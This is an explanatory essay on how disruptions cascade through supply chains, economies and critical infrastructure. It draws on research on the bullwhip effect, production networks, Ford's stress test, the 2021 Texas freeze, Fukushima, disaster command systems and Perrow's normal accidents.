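Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name "bullwhip effect" after noticing that babies used diapers at a steady rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated and wholesalers' orders fluctuated even more. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how large the effect must be for a retailer that follows a sensible routine. The retailer forecasts demand by averaging its sales over the last p periods. Each period, it orders enough to cover forecast demand over the lead time L, the delay between placing an order and receiving it.

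Suppose that delivery takes two weeks and the retailer averages five weeks of sales. One week it sells 10 units more than usual, so it orders 10 extra to replace them. Its average also rises by 2 units a week, and because it wants two weeks of stock at the new rate, it orders another 4. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, and the retailer orders 4 fewer than it otherwise would. Each week's sales thus affect orders twice, first with a weight of 1 + L/p and later with a weight of −L/p. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

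(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

For L = 2 and p = 5, this gives 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12. The formula is a lower bound for the many retailers that also adjust their safety stock to recent forecast errors.

A wholesaler that sees only the retailer's orders has to forecast those, and its own orders vary even more. Without shared sales data, the bound multiplies at each stage, so over three such stages the variance grows at least 2.12³ ≈ 9.5 times. *The Bullwhip Effect*, a chapter by the same researchers, covers the case where every stage can see what customers buy. The lead times then add up to 6 before they enter the formula, which gives a bound of 6.28. Sharing data therefore reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Halving the lead time at every stage would reduce it more in this example, because the bound falls to 1.48³ ≈ 3.2 even without shared data.

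Bulk orders, sales promotions and expected shortages also make orders swing. Buyers who think a supplier will ration its product in proportion to orders have a reason to order more than they need. Shortages moving down the chain and order swings moving up it can then reinforce each other. For example, a fire at one plant causes a shortage for its customers, who inflate their orders, and suppliers further up the chain receive orders that exceed real demand.

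### How one company can move a national economy

At the start of September 2025, a cyberattack forced Jaguar Land Rover, one of Britain's largest carmakers, to shut down its computers and stop production. Its factories began to restart on 8 October. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organizations in the UK. Most of them were affected because they had lost a customer, rather than through a security problem of their own. According to the Office for National Statistics' first estimate, British vehicle output fell by 28.6% in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off GDP growth in a month when the whole economy shrank by 0.1%.

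When a few sectors supply many others, a disruption in one of them can affect the output of the whole economy, as Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues proved in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2012). Economists used to doubt that trouble at one firm, or even in one industry, could show up in national figures, because they expected independent ups and downs to average out. In an economy of n similar sectors, one sector's bad luck tends to cancel another's good luck, and total output varies only in proportion to 1/√n.

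The extreme case is a star. Imagine ten sectors, one of which, say electricity, supplies the inputs of all ten, including its own. Every sector spends half its costs on labor and half on electricity. In the model, a sector's influence is the percentage by which total output falls when that sector's productivity drops by 1%. For electricity it is 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55, and for each of the others it is 0.5/10 = 0.05. If productivity in every sector varies independently with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard deviation of total output is

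10% × √(0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) ≈ 5.7%

With ten equally important sectors it would be 3.2%. The gap widens as the number of sectors grows. With 1,000 equal sectors the figure falls to 0.3%, but in a star with 1,000 sectors it is still 5%, because every other sector still depends on the same power company.

The American economy lies between these cases. Acemoglu and colleagues used official tables of what industries buy from each other to estimate that volatility falls more slowly than n^0.15 grows, where n is the number of sectors. At that rate, dividing the economy into 100 times as many sectors would cut volatility by about half, compared with tenfold if the sectors were evenly connected. One reason is that large industries share suppliers further up the chain. In 2008 Alan Mulally, the head of Ford, asked Congress to rescue his rivals General Motors and Chrysler, because their collapse would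 have put parts makers that Ford also needed out of business.

In this model, disruptions spread only from suppliers to customers, because the effects on suppliers happen to cancel out. But Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers were hurt when the carmaker stopped production. Measuring how far losses travel, and in which direction, requires data on individual firms.

### What earthquakes and hurricanes reveal

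When a supplier and its customer both do badly in the same quarter, either may have harmed the other, or a recession may have hurt both. Economists can use natural disasters to help separate these explanations, because disasters strike suppliers for reasons unrelated to their customers' business.

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) compares the sales growth of firms that had a supplier in a county hit by a disaster with that of firms that did not. It covers 41 major disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013. American listed companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could link suppliers to 2,051 customer firms. They left out pairs with headquarters within 300 miles of each other, since one disaster might have hit both.

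When suppliers were hit, their customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 10%, even though the suppliers in the data accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs. Sales did not later rise above normal, so the customers never made up what they had lost. For every dollar of sales that the affected suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40.

The losses appeared only when the supplier hit by the disaster made something specialized. Barrot and Sauvagnat measured specialization by whether the supplier's industry sold differentiated goods, how much the supplier spent on research, and how many patents it held. All three measures showed the same pattern, although disasters had not hit specialized suppliers any harder than others. A customer can replace standard bolts within days, but a part designed for its own product may have only one maker. The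 customer's other suppliers also lost sales, as Jaguar Land Rover's did, because a factory that lacks one part stops buying the others.

Firms that had bought from an affected supplier in the past, or would do so later, showed no such loss, which is good evidence that the damage spread through the supply link itself. The size of the effect is less certain. The data showed where a supplier had its headquarters but often not where it had its plants, which probably makes the estimate too low. Because of the reporting rule, the sample also over-represents suppliers with one dominant customer, though a check with other data on business links gave similar results.

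Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) studied a single, much larger shock, the March 2011 earthquake in Japan and the tsunami and Fukushima nuclear accident that followed. They used a credit-rating agency's records of the suppliers and customers of 750,237 firms, 20,861 of them in the disaster area. They grouped the firms outside the area by how many links separated them from a firm inside it, and compared their sales growth with that of firms further away in the network.

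| Relation to a firm in the disaster area | Fall in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customer | 3.8 |
| Customer's customer | 2.8 |
| Supplier | 3.1 |
| Supplier's supplier | 2.1 |

The damage thus spread to both suppliers and customers. The loss per firm was a quarter to a third smaller at the second step than at the first, and effects further out were smaller still. But the average firm had about five suppliers and five or six customers, so the number of exposed firms could grow much faster than the loss per firm shrank.

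Using a model to scale up from firms to the national economy, Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster cut Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of the country's output. Without links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the estimated loss would have been 0.21 points, so more than half of the damage came through those links.

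The model-based figure is less certain than the comparison between firms. The records show who traded with whom but not how much, and power shortages after the earthquake hit many firms directly, regardless of their suppliers. Still, two teams using different data on different disasters in different countries found drops of similar size among direct customers. The finding that disruptions at a supplier hurt its customers is among the best established in this field.

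### Why a sound-looking network can collapse

After those disasters, sales growth fell by a few percentage points and most firms carried on. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) asked in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* whether a supply network could also fail all at once.

In their model, a firm needs several custom-made inputs and has several possible suppliers for each. It can produce if at least one supplier of every input delivers. Take two inputs with two suppliers each. Let x be the chance that a supply relationship works, free of strikes, lost shipments or broken contracts, and let R be the share of firms that can produce. A given supplier delivers with a chance of xR, because the relationship has to work and the supplier has to be producing. Both suppliers of an input let the firm down with a chance of (1 − xR)². In a long supply chain, therefore,

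R = [1 − (1 − xR)²]²

where the outer square is there because the firm needs both inputs. When 90% of relationships work, 97% of firms can produce. At 85% it is 86% of firms, and at 84.4% it is 79%. Just below that, the only solution is R = 0. The collapse is sudden for the same reason as in Buldyrev's coupled networks: a firm needs two things at once. If each firm needed only one input, production would fade gradually and reach zero only when half of all relationships had failed.

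Elliott and colleagues call the point where output collapses a precipice. A slight weakening of all supply relationships at once, as in a credit squeeze or a pandemic, can push a large network over it. Isolated accidents don't, because x, the strength of those relationships, already accounts for them. Output stays high almost until the precipice, so years of steady output would give a manager no warning.

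For a whole range of costs and profits, firms end up exactly on such an edge. Strong supplier relationships cost money, and when everyone else's suppliers are reliable, a single firm can save a little by investing less in its own. It doesn't count the harm to firms further down the chain. A planner who cared about total output would never choose to operate there.

The cliff is sharp only in very long chains, however. If 80% of relationships work, which is below the edge, then under the same rule 82% of firms can still produce when they have three stages of custom-made parts behind them, and 42% can with ten stages. The basic model also has no stockpiles, and firms can't find a new supplier during a crisis. In real networks, production would probably fall more slowly and not stop completely. These objections affect the argument about incentives less, because it depends only on firms ignoring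 the harm their unreliability does to others.

### How few firms carry most of the risk

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) uses Hungarian tax records of sales between 91,595 companies to estimate which companies' failures would most disrupt the economy. The simulation removed one company at a time and followed the losses to its customers and suppliers, then to theirs, until nothing more changed. A company's risk index is the share of national production affected by its removal.

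In Hungary, the index was below 1% for 99.8% of companies, but about 23% for each of 32 companies. Some of the 32 were large and others were tiny, with sizes differing by a factor of up to 10,000. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a sector's influence equals its share of total sales, so revenue is enough to identify the dangerous sectors. Ranking Hungarian companies by revenue would have missed many of those with the highest index values.

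The 32 scores are so similar because about two-thirds of these firms depend on each other so heavily that if one stops, they all stop. The rest supply that group. The 32 firms therefore pose something closer to one large risk that any of them could trigger than to 32 separate risks, and protecting a few of them would do little if the others could still bring down the group.

These estimates depend heavily on which inputs a factory can do without. Diem and colleagues assumed that manufacturers need all physical inputs but can manage for a time without most services. When they treated every input as essential, 66 firms had an index of about 42%. When they treated none as essential, the high-risk group disappeared. They inferred what each firm makes from its industry code, and the index assumes that no other firm replaces the lost supply or demand. The 23% is best read as an indication of what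 could happen if a stoppage outlasted every firm's stock.

*Inferring supply networks from mobile phone data* (2021) estimated business links in a national economy from phone records and found 65 firms in a similar high-risk group. This finding supports the general pattern, but it is weak evidence for the size of the losses because the study relies on the same index. Better information on substitutes would be valuable because the results have already informed government work on supply-chain risk, as *ESRIcascade.jl* (2026) notes.

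### Ford's stress test

A company can't wait for national tax data, and it can rarely estimate how likely a given factory is to burn down. David Simchi-Levi of MIT and his colleagues developed a method with Ford that doesn't require such an estimate, and described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2014. The method is to work out what would happen if a supplier site stopped, whatever the cause.

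The method compares time to recover, which is how long a lost supplier or service takes to return to normal, with time to survive, which is how long an operation can continue without it. Customers never notice the disruption if the time to survive is longer. Otherwise, production is lost for the difference between the two times.

A computer model removes one site for its time to recover and finds the company's best response, which may be to use up stock, buy elsewhere or idle the least profitable assembly lines. It records the lost output or profit, restores the site and moves on to the next. A second calculation finds each site's time to survive. This figure is especially useful because it relies mostly on data the company already has, whereas estimates of recovery time come from suppliers, who have a reason to be optimistic. Managers can then question the recovery estimates that matter.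 If the company can survive six months without a site, they don't need to know whether recovery would take three weeks or five.

Suppose that a plant builds 1,000 cars a day, each with a $2 seal from one supplier. The plant has 14,000 seals in stock or on the way, and another firm could supply 300 a day at once. The plant uses up its stock at 700 a day, so

time to survive = 14,000 / (1,000 − 300) = 20 days

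If the supplier needs 56 working days to rebuild after a fire, the plant loses 700 cars a day for 36 days, or 25,200 cars. At a profit of $3,000 per car, that is $75.6 million in lost profit. In a normal year of 250 working days, the carmaker spends only $500,000 on these seals.

Ford's results were similar. About 61% of the supplier sites analyzed could have stopped without affecting profits, while about 2% would have done serious damage. The most damaging sites included many from which Ford bought relatively little. A car needs all its parts, so a missing seal stops production as surely as a missing engine. But purchasing departments tend to rank suppliers by how much they spend on them. They visit the engine maker, check its finances and line up an alternative, but pay much less attention to the maker of a $2 seal.

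Carmakers faced another chip shortage in October 2025. The Dutch government had taken control of the chipmaker Nexperia in a dispute over its Chinese owner, and China responded by blocking exports from the plant that packages most of the company's chips. Nexperia makes simple components that often cost only a few cents, but the shortage led Honda to stop production at a plant in Mexico and cut back elsewhere in North America. Honda estimated that this would reduce its annual operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or $1 billion.

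### What protection costs

Cheap parts are also cheap to stockpile. To close the 36-day gap in the example, the carmaker needs 25,200 more seals, which cost $50,400. If storage and tied-up capital cost 20% of that a year, the extra stock costs about $10,000 a year and prevents a loss of $75.6 million. It pays for itself even if such a fire happens only once in 7,500 years, so the carmaker doesn't need a good estimate of the risk.

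For a $1,500 gearbox with the same gap, the extra stock would cost $37.8 million to buy and about $7.6 million a year to hold. It is worth holding only if the supplier fails at least once every ten years or so. The decision here depends heavily on how likely a failure is, and a second supplier or a faster recovery plan may be a better investment.

These calculations leave out what a buffer does when there is no disruption. *Balancing Resilience and Efficiency*, a review by Lücker, Timonina-Farkas and Seifert, found that most models of such measures leave this out too. Extra stock, for instance, also lets a firm meet an unexpected rise in demand, so part of its cost would be worth paying even if disruptions never happened.

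Buffers against lost supply can also make orders less stable for everyone further up the chain if a firm manages them badly. Many companies set their safety stock in weeks of forecast demand, which works like a longer lead time in the bullwhip formula. If the retailer with a two-week lead time holds an extra week of stock, L rises from 2 to 3 and the variance of its orders rises from 2.12 to 2.92 times that of its sales. A fixed reserve that does not change with each new forecast avoids this, although filling it during a shortage still adds to the surge in orders.

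A long enough disruption will exhaust any buffer a company can afford. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota had its suppliers hold two to six months' worth of chips. This helped it keep building cars in early 2021, when a chip shortage was forcing competitors to close plants. But the shortage continued, the pandemic shut factories in Southeast Asia, and Toyota cut its planned global output for September 2021 by 40%.

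A second supplier seems better for a long disruption because it can keep delivering for as long as it stays in business. Diem and colleagues also found that adding alternative suppliers lowered the risk index of some of the most dangerous firms. But two suppliers may buy from the same source. Before the 2011 earthquake, a single Merck plant in Onahama, near Fukushima, made Xirallic, a shimmering pigment used in many car paints. When the plant closed, several carmakers had to restrict the colors they offered, and a second paint supplier was no help if it used the same pigment.

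A second supplier protects a buyer less if both suppliers depend on the same plant without the buyer knowing, just as a backup communication link protects less if it shares a weakness with the main link. If each of two suppliers fails independently in 2% of years, a buyer loses both in one year in 2,500. If both also depend on a plant that fails in 1% of years, the buyer loses both in about one year in 96. To find such plants, a company has to ask its suppliers about their own suppliers, and so on up the chain. Ford's supply chain had as many as ten tiers, and suppliers don't always want to reveal where they buy.

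Finished parts in the buyer's own warehouse eventually run out, but until then they protect the buyer whichever plant has failed, including one the buyer has never heard of.

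## What have disaster researchers learned about cascades and containing them?

Disaster researchers study the response to a disaster together with the way the damage spreads, because the spreading damage can hinder rescuers when they have little time. A power outage in a city may stop the water pumps, phones and fuel deliveries that rescuers need. In freezing weather, people in the city also have much less time than a factory that runs out of parts, which can stand idle until the next delivery.

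### Dominoes and escalation points

In *A definition of cascading disasters and cascading effects*, Pescaroli and Alexander (2015) argued that cascades branch, and that a later event can do at least as much harm as the event that triggered it. People often compare such disasters to a row of falling dominoes, but each domino knocks over only the next, and the last falls no harder than the first.

In July 2001, a freight train carrying acid derailed and burned in a tunnel under Baltimore. *Preparing for the Domino Effect in Crisis Situations* (Klaver, van Buul and colleagues, 2014) describes how firefighters let the train burn, not knowing that a water main, a power cable and fiber-optic lines ran through the same tunnel. The main burst, flooded downtown streets and left the firefighters short of water. More than 1,200 buildings lost power, and the melted fibers slowed internet traffic far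 beyond the city.

The tunnel was what Pescaroli and Alexander call an escalation point, a place where several weaknesses meet and the damage grows. The weaknesses can be physical or social, such as a regulator that doesn't enforce its rules or residents too poor to leave. *What are cascading disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) traces this view to scholars of the early 1980s who argued that vulnerability is the root cause of a disaster and that an earthquake or flood only triggers it.

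A planner who accepts this looks for the points whose loss would do the most harm, rather than choosing a hazard, such as a once-in-a-century flood, and listing its effects. The planner then asks what would follow if those points failed for any reason. Ford's stress test applies the same method to supplier sites.

Investigators who search a disaster area for weaknesses will always find some, and they seldom search the towns where similar weaknesses did no harm. The argument is therefore more convincing when it compares places that faced the same hazard but fared differently because of how people had prepared. The 2021 Texas freeze and the 2011 Japanese tsunami both allow such comparisons.

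### Texas, February 2021

Gas-fired power plants depend on gas wells and processing plants, which need electricity for their pumps and compressors. This interdependence worked well enough in Texas until mid-February 2021, when Arctic air froze equipment in both systems at once. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversee the American grid, investigated the outages. Their report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), is the fullest official account.

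The crisis began when wellheads froze and some operators shut down early to protect their equipment. Gas output fell while households were turning up the heating. According to FERC, Texas gas production dropped 70.1% below its January average. Some power plants froze too, and others could not get enough gas at the pressure they needed.

Soon after 1 a.m. on 15 February, demand for electricity began to exceed supply. An American grid runs at 60 cycles per second and slows down when supply falls short. The frequency stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there for nine minutes, more power plants would have disconnected automatically to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have collapsed. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, ordered utilities to cut off customers, eventually reducing demand by up to 20,000 megawatts.

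The power cuts saved the grid but also reduced the gas supply. Few gas companies had registered their sites as critical, so utilities did not know to spare them. NBC DFW reports that the loss of power helped shut down some gas wells. That left less fuel for power plants, and the cuts lasted longer.

A simple sum shows why this matters. Suppose that the grid is short of 1,000 megawatts, and that every 100 megawatts of cuts stops enough gas to put another 20 megawatts of generation out of action. The operator then has to cut

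1,000 + 200 + 40 + … = 1,000 / (1 − 0.2) = 1,250 megawatts.

This is the branching formula again, with a propagation rate of 0.2. Sparing the gas sites removes the extra 250 megawatts and has almost no downside, since the sites use little power.

Over two days, an average of about 34,000 megawatts of ERCOT's generation was unavailable, nearly half of what it had expected to have. FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities* reports that 4.5 million Texans lost power and more than 200 people died. Many victims died of cold in their homes. Water treatment plants lost power and pipes burst, so more than 14 million people had to boil their tap water.

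The event was a common-cause failure that a cascade between the gas and power systems made deeper and longer. The inquiry ranked frozen equipment at power plants as the leading cause of the outages and the gas shortage second. Power loss accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in gas production, and that fall had begun before ERCOT ordered any power cuts.

The weakness was also an old one. After a similar freeze in 2011, federal investigators had urged Texas power companies to protect their plants against cold, and many did too little. In 2021, 81% of the freeze-related outages at power plants occurred at temperatures the plants were specified to withstand. El Paso, in the far west of the state, had invested in winter protection after 2011, and only a few thousand customers there lost power, mostly for minutes. This supports Pescaroli and Alexander's view, but winter protection may not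 be the only reason El Paso fared better, because the city belongs to the western US grid and could also draw on power from other states.

### Fukushima, March 2011

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. An hour later, the heat is still about 1.5% of full power, or about 36 megawatts for the second reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. Unless pumps carry that heat away, the water around the fuel boils off and the fuel melts.

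The plant's safety systems worked at first. When the earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, the three running reactors shut down as designed. The shaking cut the power lines to the plant, and the emergency diesel generators started within seconds.

About 50 minutes later, a tsunami 14 to 15 meters high came over defenses built for about six and disabled nearly all of the plant's many backups. It wrecked the seawater pumps and flooded the basements that housed most of the generators and much of the switchgear, the equipment that routes power around the plant. Some generators elsewhere stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear was under water.

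Reactors 1 and 2 lost their batteries as well, so the operators worked by flashlight with few working instruments. For hours they did not realize that reactor 1's emergency cooling had stopped. The reactor's fuel melted and gave off hydrogen, which blew up the reactor building on the afternoon of 12 March.

From then on, each reactor's failure made it harder to save the others. The explosion tore up a cable that workers had just laid to bring power to reactor 2, along with hoses for pumping in seawater. Reactor 3 exploded on 14 March and damaged the fire engines and hoses meant for reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 also flowed through shared ventilation pipes into the building of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core, and blew up the building a day later.

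Two other plants on the same coast survived the tsunami. Onagawa was closer to the epicenter but escaped most of the flooding because its builders had chosen a higher site. At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometers south of Daiichi, the tsunami knocked out most of the cooling pumps, but one outside power line still worked. By the end of 13 March some 200 workers had laid nine kilometers of heavy cable by hand, and on 14 March the operators restored cooling to the three reactors that had lost it.

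Tokyo Electric Power, which owned both Fukushima plants, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 meters was possible at Daiichi, but had put off acting on it. In 2012 a commission of the Japanese parliament called the accident "manmade". The contrast with Onagawa suggests that this judgment was more than hindsight, although luck also mattered, since Daini might have had a similar accident without its one surviving power line.

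The evacuation, meant to protect people from radiation, was itself an escalation point. The earthquake and tsunami killed about 1,600 people directly in Fukushima Prefecture. Officials there have attributed more than 2,300 further deaths to the aftermath, many of them among old people who had to leave hospitals and care homes in a hurry. The evacuation plans had barely considered how to move frail patients or where to take them.

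### Are long cascades common?

Texas and Fukushima are famous because they went so badly wrong, and a list of famous disasters says nothing about how far an ordinary failure spreads. The Dutch research organization TNO has tried to find out by keeping a daily record of infrastructure failures in the news. Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe*, used it to study 1,749 failures in 29 European countries. Energy failures started 60% of the cascades between sectors, and failures of telecommunications or the internet 28%. An energy failure that spread disrupted about two other services on average. (This is not a propagation rate, because it leaves out energy failures that did not spread.)

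van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues (2011), in *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures*, examined 830 reports of incidents in the Netherlands and found much the same pattern. Cascades were not rare, but most ended quickly, and nearly all ran one way, out of energy or telecommunications. Two-way failures like the one in Texas hardly appeared. According to Klaver and colleagues, who also worked with TNO's data, common cascades seldom go beyond two or three steps.

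Newspapers are an uneven source, though. The database includes power cuts only if they affect at least 10,000 customers, so it misses most small failures and probably overstates how often failures spread. Reporters also tend to miss the later steps of a cascade. Klaver and colleagues give the example of a repair engineer who arrives late because the mobile network is down, which no newspaper would report. Cascades may therefore be somewhat longer than the records show.

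*How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises* (Bahmani, 2026) reviews 43 cascading disasters between 1980 and 2025 and finds a median of six steps in the moderate cases and seven in the most complex. This seems to contradict the findings above, but Bahmani searched for studies of cascading disasters and then excluded the smaller cascades, so short ones had little chance of appearing. The steps also differ from those above because they include landslides and homelessness as well as infrastructure failures.

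Both results can be true. If each step had a 30% chance of leading to another, only about 73 failures in 100,000 would run for six steps or more, but a researcher who collected just those 73 would see only long cascades. As far as anyone can tell from news reports, short cascades are common and long ones are rare.

A short cascade can still do great harm if it spreads widely. Mühlhofer, Bresch and Koks (2024), in *Infrastructure failure cascades quintuple risk of storm and flood*, simulated 700 past floods and tropical cyclones in 30 countries. Cascades caused 64% to 89% of the disruptions to basic services, and in nearly three out of four events they reached people outside the area the storm or flood hit. These results rest on assumptions about which services rely on which infrastructure, since nobody has a full map of which clinic draws power from which substation. But it makes sense that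 one power station failing, and cutting off everyone it serves, can affect far more people than a long chain of small failures.

The two kinds of evidence also support different policies. Van Eeten and colleagues concluded that their findings weaken the case for more intrusive government oversight of infrastructure, because operators already stop most cascades. This argument holds if the aim is to reduce the number of cascades, but it is much weaker if most of the harm comes from a few events like the Texas freeze, which could easily be absent from a database of several hundred Dutch incidents.

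Bahmani's cases are more useful for showing what the worst cascades have in common. Bahmani linked each failure to one or more of five underlying weaknesses, and 73% of the links were to either missing backups or close connections between systems. Longer chains were not clearly worse. Which services failed mattered more, above all power, water, transport and the monitoring of the hazard itself. The percentages are rough because one person classified all the links, using categories chosen in advance. Still, both cases above fit the pattern.

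### Who gives the orders

In the fall of 1970, wildfires in Southern California killed 16 people and destroyed about 700 buildings. Fire crews from different agencies arrived with incompatible radios, different words for the same equipment and no agreement on who was in charge. The agencies responded by developing the Incident Command System, which the federal government made the national standard in 2004.

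The agency responsible for the incident appoints one incident commander, who sets the objectives. Under the commander, one section carries out the work, another plans ahead, a third finds supplies and a fourth tracks the costs. Everyone reports to only one boss, and no boss directs more than about seven people, ideally five. If every boss directs five people, the three levels below the commander contain 155 people (5 + 25 + 125). The structure grows and shrinks with the incident. A new commander takes over only after a briefing. If several agencies have legal responsibility, their leaders form a unified command and agree on a single plan.

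The commander has authority only over people and equipment assigned to the incident. That is usually enough for a fire, but a cascade soon reaches organizations outside the commander's authority, such as power companies, hospitals and phone networks. In Texas, ERCOT could order utilities to cut demand but could not make gas producers keep their wells running.

### When everyone counts on the same help

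No town keeps enough fire engines for its worst day. Under mutual aid agreements, neighboring towns promise to help each other, so each can keep a smaller reserve. American states do this through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996. A governor declares an emergency and asks for help, other states offer people and equipment at a stated cost, and the requesting state pays. The compact settles in advance who is liable for accidents and whether a nurse licensed in one state may work in another. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, states sent nearly 66,000 people through the compact.

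States can refuse to send what they need at home, so the arrangement works best when disasters are local. Imagine ten hospitals that share two mobile generators, where each hospital needs a generator in 5% of weeks. If their needs are unrelated, the pool falls short in only about 1.2% of weeks. If the same storms hit all ten, the pool falls short every time it is needed, in 5% of weeks, and eight hospitals go without a generator, even though each hospital's written plan looks the same in both cases.

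After Katrina, federal auditors found that hospitals and nursing homes had contracts with transport companies that might have promised the same vehicles to several of them. Klaver and colleagues describe a similar problem with fuel. A hospital on its emergency generator needs diesel instead of grid power, but the same blackout may have stopped the pumps at the fuel depot and blocked the roads. According to Alexander and Pescaroli, British hospitals are supposed to keep enough diesel for 11 days, but few test their generators adequately and many maintain them poorly.

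The remedy is much the same as for hidden suppliers in a supply chain. Someone has to collect the plans of all the hospitals in a region and add up what they expect from each contractor. A single hospital can't do this, because it doesn't see the other hospitals' contracts.

Aid may also no longer match what a country needs by the time it arrives. In *How critical infrastructure orients international relief in cascading disasters*, Pescaroli and Kelman studied the 2002 Czech floods, Hurricane Katrina and the 2011 disaster in Japan, and found that infrastructure failures changed what the affected country needed while aid was already under way. In 2002, for instance, floodwater swamped a chemical plant, turning the flood into a pollution emergency.

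### The boats of Manhattan

On 11 September 2001, the attack on the World Trade Center closed the bridges, tunnels and subways out of Lower Manhattan, and people fled to the water's edge. There was no plan for evacuating them by water, but ferries, tugboats and pleasure craft began taking them off before anyone asked. The Coast Guard then radioed for all available boats, and the boats carried between 300,000 and 500,000 people that day.

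James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf interviewed people involved for *American Dunkirk* (2016) and found a good deal of order in the evacuation. Captains knew the harbor and often each other. Crews wrote destinations on bedsheets and hung them over the side so that passengers could line up for the right boat. Coast Guard officers and harbor pilots directed traffic from a pilot boat. They let captains ignore some rules, such as passenger limits, but enforced others that kept boats from colliding.

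The city government had to improvise too, because its emergency operations center was in a building that caught fire and collapsed that afternoon. Within days it set up a new center on a Hudson River pier, where it had been preparing a bioterrorism drill for 12 September. The people who had worked in the old center knew whom to call and what the new one had to do.

This success depended on calm weather and a harbor full of boats with professional crews, conditions that many disasters lack. At Fukushima Daiichi, workers improvised just as bravely when they pumped seawater into the reactors with fire engines, but much of the water ran off into other parts of the plant, and they had no instruments to detect this. Researchers also hear more about improvisation that worked, because the people who did it survived and are willing to talk about it.

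Field studies like these have contributed to a long dispute about how much command a disaster response needs. By the early 1990s, decades of field research had found that survivors rarely panic, neighbors do most of the early rescues, and organizations keep working. In *Community Emergency Planning* (1994), the sociologist Russell Dynes used these findings to criticize plans based on a military model, which assume that disasters cause chaos and that only firm control can restore order. He wanted planners to coordinate the efforts of neighbors and organizations rather than try to command them.

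Defenders of the Incident Command System reply that it is more flexible than its critics think. Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied a large California fire department and found that commanders routinely reshaped the structure, swapped roles and let crews improvise within limits. But when Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre (2006) looked at nine disasters, they found that the system worked best when responders already knew each other and the tasks were routine for them.

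These findings are compatible, because a fire department is the kind of organization in which Buck and colleagues would expect the system to work. A cascade tends to bring together people who have never met to solve problems that are no one's job. The evidence for a single chain of command is weakest in those conditions, although the Manhattan evacuation suggests that someone still has to coordinate the response.

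### Do exercises and plans help?

Alexander and Pescaroli (2021) suggest that guidelines and tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined disaster, may be the best tools available against cascades. This is an expert judgment, and there is little hard evidence for it. Elena Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed research on exercises for health emergencies and found that most studies measured whether participants felt more confident or knew more afterward, while very few measured whether a later response went better. Disasters are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. Comparing places is also hard, because those that hold many exercises usually have more money and better managers.

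The 2011 tsunami in Japan provides striking evidence for preparation. Schools in the city of Kamaishi had drilled for tsunamis for years, and nearly all of their roughly 3,000 pupils survived. In one district, pupils ran to the official refuge, judged it too low and moved to higher ground before the water covered the refuge. Their teachers had taught them not to trust the hazard map. At Okawa Elementary School, further down the coast, the emergency manual named no suitable refuge. Staff kept the children in the schoolyard for most of the 50 minutes they had before the water arrived, although there was a hill behind the school, and 74 pupils died.

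The comparison is persuasive because it shows, minute by minute, what the training changed. But the cases are extreme and were picked out afterward, and running uphill is a simple skill that children can practice in full. People can't rehearse most of what would happen in a regional blackout through a tabletop exercise.

Exercises are better established as a way to find weaknesses, but the weaknesses they find are not always fixed. A public inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing found that the police officer in charge of the first response had too much to do at once, a problem that earlier exercises had exposed. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana worked through an imaginary hurricane called Pam that flooded New Orleans and trapped many residents who had no cars. When Hurricane Katrina did the same 13 months later, the plan for moving residents without cars was still unfinished,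 partly because the Federal Emergency Management Agency had canceled follow-up meetings for lack of travel money.

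## Are accidents inevitable in complex systems?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some systems would have serious accidents whatever their operators did. He called these "normal accidents" because they follow from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. In his view, the better training, clearer warnings or extra backups that investigators usually recommend after an accident would not prevent all of them.

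### Three Mile Island

Perrow's main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. He analyzed it in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* in 1981 and set out the full theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*.

The reactor had two water loops. The first carried heat from the core to the second, where it made steam for the turbine. Early that morning the pumps in the second loop stopped, probably because about a cupful of leaked water had triggered a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but valves that workers had left closed after maintenance blocked the water. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but then stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve was closed, but it showed only that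 the control system had sent the signal to close it. *Book Review*, a detailed university summary of Perrow's book, puts all these failures within the first 13 seconds.

Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, but they could see that a tank connected to the core was filling up. They had learned in training that a full tank could lead to burst pipes, so they cut back the emergency water supply, and the fuel overheated.

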